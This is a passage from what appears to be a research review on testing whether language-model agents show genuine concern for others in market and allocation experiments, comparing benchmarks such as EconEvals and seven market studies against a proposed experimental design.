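Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that following the universal rule has much the same effect as falsely believing that one's own choice influences the other person's. If the buyer and seller are copies of one language model, that belief is close to the truth, because a copy in the seller's role would probably choose the same way. Even a completely selfish agent that did not yet know its role would then refuse to sell whenever the buyer's loss was larger than the seller's gain. Researchers should therefore state in the prompt that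 a different system will choose if the roles are reversed.

### Tests of efficiency against equality

Researchers have already built some standard measures of how models divide gains between others. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) includes litmus tests, which measure a model's tendencies in situations with no right answer. In the test of efficiency against equality, the agent assigns tasks to workers who differ in productivity. Giving the more productive workers most of the tasks increases output, while spreading the tasks out makes workers' pay more equal.

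The February 2026 version of EconEvals scores 16 models on competency and reliability as well as tendency. The first two scores are worth copying, because without them a model that cannot find an equal division will look like one that does not favor equality. Fish and colleagues caution against reading the scores in absolute terms, so the test is better for comparing models than for deciding how strongly any one of them favors equality.

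Having the agent act as a manager who divides other people's pay is a poor substitute for a test of concern in trade, because the agent gives up nothing of its own. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, has the same limitation, since its models hand out tasks to recipients who would make more or less productive use of them. The agent's own stake matters in practice, because Hosseini and Khanna found that all their models divided goods differently when they were among the recipients, whereas being a recipient had no significant effect on people's answers.

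Equality also differs from concern, as the fairness persona in Horton and colleagues' sharing games showed. In an example from Hosseini and Khanna, the equal division gives two people 35 units of value each, while another gives both of them more, 45 and 65. A test of equality would give an agent a lower score for choosing the second.

### How the market studies compare

The next table rates seven market studies against the design. "Stakes varied" means the researchers changed the cost of kindness or its benefit to the counterparty while keeping everything else the same.

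| Study | Kindness costs the agent | No future dealings or penalties | Stakes varied | Instructions varied | Check for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlei and Meub, one-shot markets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Comprehension questions |
| *Who Should Know What?* | Yes, dollar for dollar | Yes | No | No | Comparison with theory |
| *Artificial Institutions* | Under some rules | No | No | No | Comparison with theory |
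| Struski and colleagues | Only in posted quotes | No | No | No | Comparison with people and theory |
| Agrawal and colleagues, metal market | Yes, dollar for dollar | No | No | Partly | Comparison with theory |
| Fish and colleagues, two-seller pricing | Yes | No | No | Partly | Test with a single seller |
| Wang and colleagues, BazaarBench | Yes | No | No | Yes | Records of items and promises |

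Erlei and Meub's one-shot markets come closest to this design. They would need some versions in which cheating costs the consumer less than $10 and others in which it costs more, and a principal who says that either choice is acceptable. None of the seven studies compared a counterparty that represents someone with one that nobody owns, though adding a sentence to the prompt would often be enough to do so.

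*Artificial Institutions* is a good example of how to change one thing at a time. Its four buyers and four sellers have the same payoffs under all five sets of rules, so differences between the markets cannot come from the stakes or the size of the group. A test of concern could instead keep the rules fixed and change the stakes.

If an agent passed every check, matched the caring column in every row, and chose the same way with and without the reminder about roles, then self-interest, simple obedience and random error would be poor explanations for its choices. The choices would fit an other-regarding preference, but the agent's motive would still be unknown. A model that had learned to imitate considerate people could make the same choices, and so could one that applied a rule such as "spend up to 40 cents for every dollar a real buyer gains". Adding rows to the table would not distinguish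 the caring agent from the one with this rule, because both would choose the same way in every row.
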